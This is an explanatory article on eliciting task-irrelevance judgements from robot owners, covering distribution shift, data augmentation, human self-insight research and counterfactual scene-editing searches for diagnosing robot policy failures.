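# Asking end users which visual features should not affect a task

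## What a task-irrelevance judgement is

A task-irrelevance judgement is a person's answer when asked whether a machine that works from images should still do the same thing if a particular feature of the scene were different. Robot builders want these judgements because learned systems often come to depend on details that nobody intended them to use. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a household robot that learns at the factory to handle ceramic and metal mugs. When its new owner, whose mug is glass, says "get my mug", the robot crashes into the coffee table.

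The robot learned a policy at the factory, a rule that turns what the camera sees into arm movements. Such a rule can behave arbitrarily on scenes unlike those in its training. A gap between training and use is usually called distribution shift. The shift can be in the scene, as with the glass mug, or in the goal. Peng and colleagues also describe a robot that has learned "get the fruit" from apples alone and then meets an owner who would be happy with any fruit.

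Newer robots still have this problem. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements, learn from far larger datasets. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, including one of these models, on 28 simulated tasks under 19 kinds of disturbance, including changes to an object's colour and texture. They found clear limits in how well the policies generalised. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven such models succeeded in 79 to 97% of undisturbed trials and about 40 to 63% of disturbed ones. The disturbed trials included problems that a user's judgement could not fix, such as blocked views and delayed movements. A distracting object in the scene did less harm, but the models still kept on average only 78% of their undisturbed success.

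If the owner does not care what the mug is made of, the robot needs invariance to material, meaning that it should behave the same when the material changes. Data augmentation is an easy way to achieve this. An engineer takes a recording of the arm fetching a mug, uses an image editor to redraw the mug in other materials, leaves the arm's movements unchanged, and trains the policy further on the copies. The engineer then doesn't have to record a separate demonstration for each material.

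The altered recordings are right only if material makes no difference to the owner. The designer cannot know this in advance, and neither the image nor the instruction shows it. If the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup, "get my mug" means the ceramic one, and the altered recordings teach the robot to bring the wrong object.

Watching the owner is of limited help, because one correction can have several explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The same pull moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead has a language model pick out the features that a typical human would consider necessary for the task, and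 drops the rest. This is a sensible way to exclude an apple or a fork when the task concerns a laptop and a coffee, but it does little for the mug, where the answer depends on what this particular owner wants. Peng and colleagues therefore propose asking the owner.

### The same action, whatever the value

A visual feature is a nameable property of a scene, such as an object's colour, shape or presence (some papers say "concept"). It is task-irrelevant if, for the user's goal, the desired action stays the same when the feature takes another value. Otherwise it is task-relevant. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, gave the idea an exact form for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from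 then on. A feature is irrelevant at s if there is a single action a such that

Q(s′, a) ≥ Q(s′, a′)

for every alternative action a′ and every situation s′ that differs from s in that feature at most. One action, in other words, is best or tied for best whatever value the feature takes. If this holds at every s, the feature is irrelevant to the whole task. For the mug, the reward inside Q has to be the owner's own. Put in a different owner's reward and the verdict may flip.

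The definition concerns the robot's actions, not the owner's goal. A mug on a higher shelf is still the mug the owner wants, but the arm has to move differently to reach it, so location is task-relevant. Peng and colleagues count a changed location as relevant in all their test tasks. They note that the robot can reuse its ceramic-mug movements for a glass mug of similar size and shape. But if glass needed a softer grip, material would be relevant even for an owner who sincerely says that any mug will do. The abstract of *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* makes a related distinction between an agent that has inferred the wrong goal and one that does not know how to act towards the right one. Owners are authorities on the goal, but they may know no more than the designer about the grip.

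Jong and Stone point out that two features can each be irrelevant on their own but not as a pair. Suppose the owner's mug is the only blue one in the cupboard and also the only one with a chipped handle. The robot can find the mug by either its colour or its chip, so it can ignore one of them but not both. An owner who correctly judges each feature irrelevant on its own has therefore not agreed to training that varies both at once.

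### How far a "yes" reaches

An owner who agrees that a feature is irrelevant may mean that any value of it is acceptable. For example, one of Peng and colleagues' test environments is a simple navigation game in which an agent heads for a coloured goal. When the instruction is to go to any goal, a goal of any colour is acceptable.

Or the owner may accept only some values, such as a blue or green mug but not a red one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot record such an answer, because it treats irrelevance as covering either one specific value or all of them. After a "yes", their procedure makes training copies with every value available in the editor. Their largest environment, a simulated arm that moves objects about a table, has 81 colours, so an owner who was thinking of two would be treated as having approved all 81.

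A feature can also be irrelevant in some situations and relevant in others. Jong and Stone use a simulated taxi that collects a passenger from one of four marked places on a five-by-five grid and delivers the passenger to another. While the taxi is on its way to the pick-up, the destination doesn't affect where it should drive. Once the passenger is aboard, the destination matters in all but four squares, where the walls make driving north a best move whatever the destination. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe that a robot's distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off and matters more as the stove heats up, so they treat relevance as a matter of degree. Their study with 12 people also found that such conditional preferences differ from person to person. In work by Ngui and colleagues, a robot has to keep away from a laptop when carrying an open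 cup but not when carrying a closed one.

The form of the question determines which of these the answer can express. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) sorted the questions that people ask about features while learning a task from demonstrations. For the mug, these would be "Does the material matter?", "Does it have to be ceramic?", "Can it be glass?" and "What can it be made of?" A "yes" to "Can it be glass?" permits one material, while a "no" to "Does the material matter?" permits every material in every setting, unless the user adds a condition and the robot can take it in. In a second experiment, a robot questioned 18 people, and most answered with only yes or no. One of them wrote afterwards that the "yes" about a way of pouring cereal applied only to a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz warn that forcing a yes or no can yield inaccurate information,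 and suggest that robots should be able to interpret "sometimes".

### Does, predicts, should

The word "matter" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks whether a feature matters may be asking whether it affects what the system does now, whether it helps to predict the right answer, or whether it should affect what the system does. A task-irrelevance judgement concerns only the last of these.

The three questions can have different answers for the same feature, as in a driving example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A neural network learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. Its input shows the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. The light therefore affects the network's braking, and it predicts braking very well in the recordings,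 but it should have no influence because it is only an effect of braking. A pedestrian in the road also predicts braking and should cause it, but the network's braking does not depend on the pedestrian.

Testing how well a network predicts will not expose the mistake. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a video-game city. On recordings kept back from training, a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrated actions better than one without it. When driving, it averaged 6.49 collisions against the other network's 3.38, though with a wide spread around both figures. An intervention would expose the mistake, by switching the brake light on and off to see whether the human driver's braking changes. This test still relies on a person, but uses their behaviour instead of their words.

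Researchers themselves move between these questions. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on correlations that a model ought not to use. In 44% of them the complaint was that the correlation fails to carry over to new data, and in 36% that it is not relevant to the task, with some papers able to count towards both figures. Only 4% relied on a causal definition. In one case, a pneumonia detector had learned to spot the metal token that technicians place on a patient during a chest X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it was a useful clue to how common the disease was. The clue might keep working on new patients from the same hospitals, but a physician would still not want to base a diagnosis on it. Bell and Wang conclude that a correlation is rarely spurious because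 of a property of the data, and more often because of what the developer or user intends. If they are right, a larger dataset of the same kind cannot replace the user's answer.

In the mug case, the owner might answer the wrong question. A counterfactual example shows the same scene with one or a few features changed, together with what the system then does. For instance, the robot might fetch a ceramic mug from the same room without trouble. This is evidence that the mug's material affects the robot now, but the owner has to judge whether it should. Peng and colleagues asked participants first what had caused the failure and then, separately, whether that feature ought to matter for the goal. An owner who confuses the two questions could call the material relevant because it made the robot crash, even though it makes no difference to the task.

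### Two ways to be wrong

Owners can be wrong about which features are irrelevant, even though their own goal sets the standard. The right answer also depends on which actions serve that goal, and owners can be mistaken about that or misunderstand the question. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by assigning the goal, which lets them check participants' answers in a way nobody can in a real kitchen. For example, a participant told to "go to the yellow goal" is wrong to call colour irrelevant.

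| | Material does not matter to the task | Material matters to the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner calls it irrelevant** | Correct acceptance: the robot learns to treat glass and ceramic mugs alike | False acceptance: the robot learns to bring the glass cup when the owner meant the ceramic mug |
| **Owner calls it relevant** | False rejection: the robot misses training that would have helped it with the glass mug | Correct rejection: the robot does not learn to ignore a difference the owner cares about |

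A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection, because it adds wrong examples to the training data, while a false rejection mostly leaves out useful ones. A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally, so it can hide how many are false acceptances.

All four cells presuppose that somebody has already asked the owner about the feature. Coming up with the features unaided is a different task. In the table-top environment of Peng and colleagues, up to four objects can appear, each with a colour and a shape. Any of those eight features may or may not matter, so there are 256 possible lists of the ones that do. A real kitchen has no fixed set of features to choose from. The owner would also have to imagine values that are not in view, whereas a proposed change shows the other value and requires only one decision. People seem to like closed questions when they are learning, too,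 since 81% of the questions asked by the 12 learners in Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment were yes/no questions. However, the owner can judge only what the machine proposes. If the search for a counterfactual selects the coffee table instead of the mug, the owner can answer correctly about the table and the robot will still fail with glass.

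## What users say when no examples are shown

The simplest way to find out which features matter is to ask users to list them. Peng and colleagues tried this in a pilot before their 20-person main experiment. Five people each worked through five randomly chosen tasks in the simulated table-top environment. They saw the robot's behavior and then selected features from the available set, without a counterfactual example. An answer was correct if it identified the true task-relevant features. None of the five did better than chance.

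This scoring is strict, because someone who finds one of two relevant features gets no more credit than someone who guesses. Peng and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 answers were right or how they calculated chance. If chance means drawing one of the 256 possible lists at random, a participant with one exact answer in five would score 20%, far above the 0.4% expected by chance, so presumably nobody got even one right. They also describe the pilot in two ways, as a test of whether people can specify the task-relevant features and of whether they can find the cause of the robot's failure. Some participants may have been answering only the question about the failure.

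### Listing too much and listing too little

When the experimenters talked to the participants afterwards, they found two kinds of mistake. The first, made by two people, was listing too many features. For the task "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects matter, because shape is what makes something a flower or a pan in this environment. These participants also listed both colours, because they could not tell how an abstract feature such as "target colour" would affect what the robot did. They seem to have been less sure about the robot than about the goal. Someone who would accept a red or a yellow flower can still worry that the arm will mishandle the yellow one. The result is a false rejection, and the robot gets no practice with unfamiliar colours.

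The other three people listed too few relevant features. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", both the shape and the colour of the goal matter, but they selected only its colour. Peng and colleagues explain that these users were looking at a pan and assumed the goal would always be one, without imagining a scene that contained, say, a blue bowl. If an engineer treats every unlisted feature as irrelevant, the training copies will show the pan in each of the environment's 28 other shapes, and the robot will learn to put the object on anything blue. This kind of error, a false acceptance, is the more harmful one, and most people in this very small group made it.

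A sample of five is limited evidence. Even if four in ten users could produce correct lists, a sample that small would include none of them about 8% of the time. The three-to-two split also doesn't show which mistake is more common. The features had rather abstract labels, whereas experiments by the roboticist Kalesha Bullard and colleagues found that people pick useful features well when the features are easy to understand. The explanations also rest partly on participants' own accounts of why they answered as they did, a kind of evidence psychologists have long distrusted. The pilot is therefore more useful for suggesting two plausible mechanisms than for estimating how often users fail.

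### Indifferent or inattentive

If the owner leaves a feature such as the pan's shape off a list, they may have considered it and dismissed it, or they may never have thought of it. Having the owner demonstrate the task several times instead of describing it might avoid this ambiguity. Features the owner cares about should stay much the same across demonstrations, and the others should vary.

Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show that demonstrations have the same ambiguity. In their example, a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance is unimportant, or perhaps the person could not control everything at once. In their model, the probability that someone demonstrates a path τ is

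P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i, such as distance from the laptop, along the path. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it while demonstrating. θᵢ and βᵢ appear only as a product, so if the product is zero, more demonstrations of the same kind will not show whether the person is indifferent (θᵢ = 0) or inattentive (βᵢ = 0).

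Their method calculates the variance across the demonstrations for each feature that a language model has judged worth considering. A variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, so the method compares each figure with the variances produced by simulated demonstrators who pursue the feature and by those who ignore it. It then selects the set of neglected features that best explains the whole pattern. For each one, the robot says aloud "I am uncertain how to handle" followed by the feature, and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. In training, the new demonstrations count heavily for the named feature and lightly for the rest, and the original ones do the reverse.

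A test that looks for high variance can miss a feature that never varied. If an owner has only ceramic mugs, every demonstration will use a ceramic mug, which would look like a firm preference for ceramic.

Merker and colleagues tried the spoken question with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person taught the arm to carry a mug under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after hearing it name the neglected feature. In their abstract, they report that targeted questions "significantly improve reward recovery", meaning that the robot comes closer to learning what the person wants. The main analysis of the user study supports this. They scored the paths the robot preferred after training as a fraction of the range of rewards in a test set. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance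 and by 0.016 when the person had watched the robot carry out its plan.

However, only the data from the first of these conditions received the special weighting, because only in that condition did the robot have information about what the person was attending to. Without the weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When all three sets received the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how to weight the demonstrations, which the robot learns by asking. The results give weaker support to the further claim in the paper's introduction that people "provide more informative corrective demonstrations" when they hear the explanation.

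The appendix gives a similar impression. The table shows participants' mean scores on the neglected feature, with standard deviations in brackets. A higher score means the arm stayed farther away.

| Neglected feature | No guidance | After the robot's own attempt | After the robot named the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the person | 0.412 (0.022) | 0.393 (0.031) | 0.418 (0.099) |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.378 (0.062) | 0.360 (0.109) | 0.380 (0.137) |

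The means barely change, but participants differ more from each other after hearing the feature's name. Merker and colleagues attribute this to two interpretations of the request. Some participants thought they should demonstrate a safe working distance and came closer to the laptop than before, while others thought they should stay as far away as possible. The name drew their attention to the feature but did not specify what the robot needed to learn about it.

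The effect on attention was clearer. Each person did two tasks in each condition, and Merker and colleagues asked which features they had emphasised. After hearing the feature's name, people reported emphasising it in 23 of 24 cases, and in 12 of those they emphasised nothing else. After watching the robot's attempt, they reported emphasising it in only 15 of 24, and in the other nine they emphasised only other features. So watching the robot fail was a poor way to learn the cause, even for people with some experience of robots and only four features to consider.

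The study cannot show whether the question distinguishes users who don't care about a feature from users who overlooked it. The experimenters told participants at the start that all four features mattered, and reminded them before each condition, so nobody was free to treat a feature as irrelevant. They also chose the neglected feature and supplied the original demonstrations, so the variance test was never tried on participants' own unprompted demonstrations. The robot also asks how to handle the laptop, which presupposes that the laptop matters. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters, as an extension for future work.

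### How well people know their own judgements

Psychologists have studied for decades the related question of whether people can say what influenced a judgement they have just made. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that they often cannot. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

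Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about what influenced them by judging what would be a plausible cause, without observing their own thinking. Their article describes a test of this idea by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long file on a job applicant, in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such facts would affect their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, participants' estimates correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. Participants' correlation was −.31 for how much they liked the applicant, and .14 and .11 for two other ratings. The outsiders were about as accurate as the participants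 on every rating, so participants' estimates seem to have been only as accurate as common sense.

Research on experts is somewhat more encouraging. In these studies, participants judge many cases described by the same few cues, such as a company's earnings and growth. Researchers fit a statistical model to the judgements to infer how much weight each cue received, then compare these weights with the ones the participants state. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies in every one that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all the same studies also found some agreement. Most of the participants were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers who, unlike mug owners, had learned rules about which cues should count. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to this training.

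People may report what they looked at instead of what affected their decisions. In one of the two experiments in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 British family doctors chose which information to see while deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of how much each item had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had chosen to see, but not of what their decisions depended on. A list of features might have the same weakness. An owner can easily list what catches the eye in the scene, but might omit the pan's shape because it does not stand out when every goal so far has been a pan.

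These experiments concern the causes of past judgements, whereas a robot's owner has to say what should matter for a goal, which is easier to know. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does, and someone who would be content with a glass mug probably knows it. The findings are more worrying when owners have to list features, because they must work out for themselves which differences would change their minds.

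### Confirming versus listing

People may recognise a correct description of their judgements more easily than they can produce one. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick their own judgement policy out of a set that included other people's. Many could, which suggests they knew more about their policies than their stated weights showed. The other experiment in the doctors' study complicates this. In it, 32 doctors tried to find their own prescribing policy among their colleagues', and they were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one inferred from their decisions. Both studies tested recognition of a whole policy, but a robot's owner would usually confirm one feature at a time.

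If recognition is easier, people should miss fewer features when confirming them than when listing them. The three people who forgot the pan's shape would at least have had to consider it. But people can still answer a direct question wrongly, as they did in another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked an open question about their reasons, students almost never mentioned the pairs. When asked specifically about the pairs, around a third said they had probably had an effect. Yet for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pairs could have affected.

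People also make the opposite error, reporting that a plausible factor had an effect when it did not. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it made similar predictions about its effect. An owner who hears a feature named might likewise reject a harmless change because it sounds important, or accept a harmful one because it sounds trivial. The name alone would not have helped the two people in the pilot who listed too much, because they already had the names in front of them and did not know what the features would do.

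Later researchers have disputed how poor self-insight is. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found evidence that participants had access to their own reasoning. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that comparing stated and inferred weights means trying to reconstruct a person's policy twice, once from their description and once from a statistical model. If the statistical model is wrong, a person with perfect insight will appear to have little. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of research, including judgements based on multiple cues, and argued that theorists had greatly exaggerated the role of unconscious influences.

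The newest challenge comes from five studies of choices like the mug owner's, reported by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People chose between options that differed in several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers allowed for different strategies when they inferred each person's process, which partly answers Rakow's objection. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the classic view that people have limited insight into their decisions. If the results hold for household objects, owners may be better at listing what matters than the older experiments imply. But these participants were reporting on choices they had already made. The three people who overlooked the pan's shape had never had to choose between a blue pan and a blue bowl, so accurate insight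 into their past choices would not have made them think of the bowl.

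## Building the counterfactual example

Showing someone a blue bowl is one way to make them think of one. Peng and colleagues do this with counterfactual examples, in which the robot repeats the task in an edited scene. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers look for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label the classifier gives it.

For the owner of the glass mug, the procedure would go like this:

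1. The robot runs its policy, reaches for the mug and hits the coffee table.
2. The owner marks the attempt as a failure. The robot cannot do this itself, because it does not know what the owner wants.
3. The owner demonstrates the task once, in the same scene and with the same glass mug.
4. Software turns the starting image into a list of objects and their features.
5. An editor changes one or more entries in the list and draws the scene that the new list describes.
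6. The policy runs again from the start, this time in the edited scene.
7. The computer compares the policy's new actions with the owner's. It tries other edits in the same way and keeps the smallest one that gives a match.

If a ceramic mug gives a match, the owner sees both attempts, learns that the material changed, and says whether material should affect the task. If no edit gives a match, the cause of the failure is probably not on the list, and there is no counterfactual example to show the owner.

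The demonstration is the most laborious step for the owner, but the search needs it because the robot has no successful attempt of its own in this scene to aim at and no score for judging whether an edited attempt is good enough. In the experiments, a simulated expert supplied the demonstrations rather than the participants. It is still unclear how well the search works with an ordinary person's clumsier demonstration.

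### The smallest edit that works

Let s be the scene in which the robot failed and Φ(s) its description. For object i and feature j, the entry Φ(s)ᵢⱼ is a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the feature's value. In the table-top environment, for example, a colour entry has 81 positions. A row with no 1 in it means that the object is absent. Let s* be the edited scene, a*ₜ the policy's action at time t in that scene, and hₜ the owner's action at the same moment of the demonstration. The search then has to

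minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s*)ᵢⱼ]

subject to |a*ₜ − hₜ| < ε for every t.

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the feature differs between the two scenes and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum is the number of changed features. The second line requires the policy's actions to stay within a small distance ε of the owner's at every step. Together, they make the search look for the fewest changes to the scene that would have made the robot act as the owner did. If the search didn't minimise the number of changes, the computer could restore the whole factory scene. That would probably fix the robot's behaviour, but the owner would not learn whether the mug, the coffee table or something else caused the problem.

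Each change adds one to the sum regardless of its size, so swapping red for a slightly darker red counts the same as swapping a pan for a bowl. If several colours would repair the behaviour, they all tie, and the search order determines which one the owner sees. Removing an object blanks both its shape and its colour, so it counts as two changes if the sum is read literally.

Because of the condition on actions, the owner only has to judge whether the edited attempt meets the goal. The demonstration worked with glass, and the policy produced nearly the same movements for ceramic, so if the edited attempt really does succeed, the arm does not need to move differently for these two materials. But the same condition rules out features such as the mug's location, because a new location calls for different movements. The condition can also be too strict. If the owner steers left around a vase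 and the policy goes right, both may succeed even though their movements don't match. Peng and colleagues measure the distance step by step, but note that measures that compare whole paths would also work.

The search must be able to run the policy, but it does not use the policy's internals or require information about which colours and shapes were in the training data.

### Counting the edits

Each object in the table-top environment has one of 29 shapes and one of 81 colours. The colours include textures such as wood, according to *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same environment. For a single object, 28 + 80 = 108 edits change one feature and 28 × 80 = 2,240 change both. Each object can take 29 × 81 = 2,349 combinations of shape and colour, so a scene with n objects has 2,349ⁿ − 1 possible edits, even without adding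 or removing objects.

| Objects | One feature changed | Two features changed | Three features changed | All possible edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 2,240 | – | 2,348 |
| 2 | 216 | 16,144 | 483,840 | 5,517,800 |
| 3 | 324 | 41,712 | 2,711,232 | about 13 billion |
| 4 | 432 | 78,944 | 7,941,888 | about 30 trillion |

A sensible search tries single changes first, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the first size that works, so its running time depends mostly on how many features have to change together. Suppose each edit and rerun takes one second. With four objects, the computer can try all the single changes in about seven minutes, all the pairs in 22 hours, and all the sets of three in three months. Trying every possible combination would take nearly a million years. A real room would take even longer, since twenty objects with five features each, and ten alternative values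 per feature, allow 1,000 single changes and 495,000 pairs.

Peng and colleagues tried every edit by brute force, which they admit may not be practical. To shorten the search, they tested whether an object's presence affected the behaviour before trying different shapes and colours for it. This saves a lot of work with distracting objects, but none with the mug, because without a mug there is nothing to fetch. Their search also used privileged information about the order of the objects, which a robot in a home would not have.

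Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that improves a score, could replace trying every value. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. Its method compresses a face into a short list of numbers, adjusts them until the classifier's output changes, and turns the result back into a face. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it cannot be used on a black-box model. It also handles one picture and one yes-or-no output, whereas a robot takes a long series of actions. And the numbers do not always correspond to features that a user could name.

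### Editing a real scene

In a simulator, step 5 is easy because the program stores every object's colour and can change it. In 2023, Peng and colleagues had to assume that a comparable editor for real scenes would become available. Image editors can now recolour or insert an object on request, but one edited image is not enough, because the policy needs a new image after every movement, and each one must show the ceramic mug from the right angle as the arm approaches it.

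One solution is to generate the later images as well. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited the starting image with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, produced matching views for the robot's other cameras, and used a video model to generate the rest. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects, as closely as they could, to check the video model's predictions. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes a similar setup in which ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds distracting objects to the robot's first view.

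The alternative is to build an editable copy of the room. *SimFoundry* (2026) constructs a simulated scene from a video and can then vary its objects, layout and task. Across seven manipulation tasks and five kinds of policy, success in the simulated scenes had an average correlation of 0.911 with success in the real ones. This is strong evidence that such copies can be used to tell which policies do better. A counterfactual example is harder to get right, because the owner sees only one rerun, and a simulator can predict success rates accurately but still get that particular attempt wrong.

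*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rerun by editing only the images from the start of an attempt and measuring how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image lies from its representations of familiar ones. The more edited images are unfamiliar to the policy, the lower the predicted success rate. In more than 500 trials with real robots, under twelve changed conditions, the predictions differed from the true success rate by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. The counterfactual search could use the same measure to rank edits quickly by how familiar they make the failed scene to the policy, then run the policy only on the best few. But this would require access to the policy's internal representations, and the familiarity score alone would not give an owner an attempt to watch.

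Image-editing tools also make changes that nobody requested, so Majumdar and colleagues generate four versions of every edit and have a vision-language model pick the best or discard them all.

### Where the list of features comes from

The search can try only the features on its list. In the table-top environment the simulator supplies this list, but for a real home someone has to write it. Majumdar and colleagues leave this to engineers, who choose changes that the robot could plausibly meet. One of their results shows how poorly people might guess which of these changes matter. Their robot had learned to pick up and place objects from over 3,000 varied demonstrations, yet raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%. A person standing unusually close, who might be expected to confuse the robot, made hardly any difference.

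Language models can make the list much less work to write. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and asked it, for each shape and colour, whether the policy would need it. For "something to drink water out of", the model has to identify which of the 29 objects hold water. In one version, a person could then add or remove features. Eighteen people tried both this version and writing the list themselves, and they were significantly faster when the model had filled it in first.

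The features that the language model labels irrelevant are the more interesting ones for a counterfactual search. A model with ordinary common sense would probably label a mug's material irrelevant to fetching it. If the robot's behaviour depends on material anyway, the owner should hear about that mismatch. A designer who passed only the "relevant" features to the search would remove the best candidates.

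A language model can also compare a person's demonstration with the robot's best attempt and name one feature that explains the difference, as in Peng, Li and colleagues' *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024). The robot learns how much weight to give the feature, tries again, and requests another if its attempt still differs. This worked better than requesting the whole list at once, which produced many irrelevant entries. In a simulated task where an arm had to keep a cup away from a laptop, the step-by-step method scored 0.90 out of 1 when the destination changed, against 0.53 for the all-at-once list. Deciding when to stop adding features was easy in these experiments because the computer could check each attempt against the true features. Peng, Li and colleagues also warn that the method works only if the language model's predictions match what the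 person wants. Asking is therefore most important for owners with unusual preferences.

Sometimes the evidence supports several explanations. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a person tells a robot to "stay away" while guiding its arm around a table, a laptop and a human. A language model compares the guided path with the shortest one and returns every interpretation of the instruction that fits. *Masked IRL* uses these interpretations as extra training data, but each could equally become a question for the owner.

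*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath et al., 2026) comes closest to replacing the brute-force search. It gives a vision-language model a few recorded attempts and their outcomes, and the model infers which changes to the surroundings would prevent another failure. This replaces hundreds of blind trials with a handful of informed guesses. The method focuses on distracting and obstructing objects, so it would be more likely to suggest moving the coffee table than changing the mug.

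Candidate features can also come from the system's own explanation of its answer. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to answer a question about an image and explain the answer. They then edited the features mentioned in the explanation and asked again. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an answer and an explanation that both fitted the edited image in only about 60% of tests. Newer models may well do better, but a feature named in an explanation is only a candidate until a rerun confirms that editing it changes the system's behaviour.

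### Learning features from interruptions

Users can contribute candidate features without naming them, by stopping the robot when it does something wrong. In *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024) propose a neural network that predicts which feature prompted the interruption, based on the robot's path, the objects' paths, and the moment the person intervened. The robot checks the prediction aloud, for example by asking whether the person wants the knife turned another way. The predicted feature then becomes an additional input to the policy.

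In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025) took the features from 13 pilot participants rather than from engineers. The participants watched a robot load a dishwasher, put bleach away, sweep up pretend glass and cut cookie dough, and explained why they had stopped it. Their reasons concerned an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects, and the robot's speed. A later experiment with 48 participants compared a robot using the paper's method, LIFI, with one that learned without such features. LIFI improved both the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust.

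Better performance does not by itself show that the robot found each person's real reason. The 2024 design assumes that people who interrupt in the same situation do so for the same reason, so it cannot distinguish an owner who dislikes the speed from one who dislikes the angle if both press the button at the same moment. Many pilot participants also waited until the task could not be saved, when the timing of an interruption reveals little about the reason for it. All three features describe how the robot moves or places things, so an owner can use them to say what the robot did wrong. They do not include colour or material, which the robot might need to ignore.

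### Choosing which change to show

Removing an object and changing its colour lead to different questions for the owner. If the robot succeeds once the coffee table is removed, the owner has to decide whether the table's presence should matter. If it succeeds once the table is white, the owner has to decide whether the table's colour should matter, and answering "irrelevant" does not mean the robot may ignore the table itself. Removal is the natural test for an object that was absent in training. For the mug, only a change of colour, shape or material makes sense.

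Adding an object is harder to control, because the designer also has to decide what it is and where it goes. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, a distracting object was relevant only if it blocked the path. Prompts for image editors therefore contain detailed restrictions. Majumdar and colleagues specify that an added rubbish bin must stand at the edge of the mat and cover nothing on it. The prompt in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* requires that the original objects stay where they are and that the task remain achievable.

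In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues let users choose for themselves which named features of an image to switch on or off. Their system adjusts the relevant parts of the image while preserving correlations between features. This should make the images more realistic, but it could be a drawback when asking about a single feature. If chipped mugs in the training images are usually blue, switching on the chip might also turn the mug blue, and the owner would be judging two changes at once.

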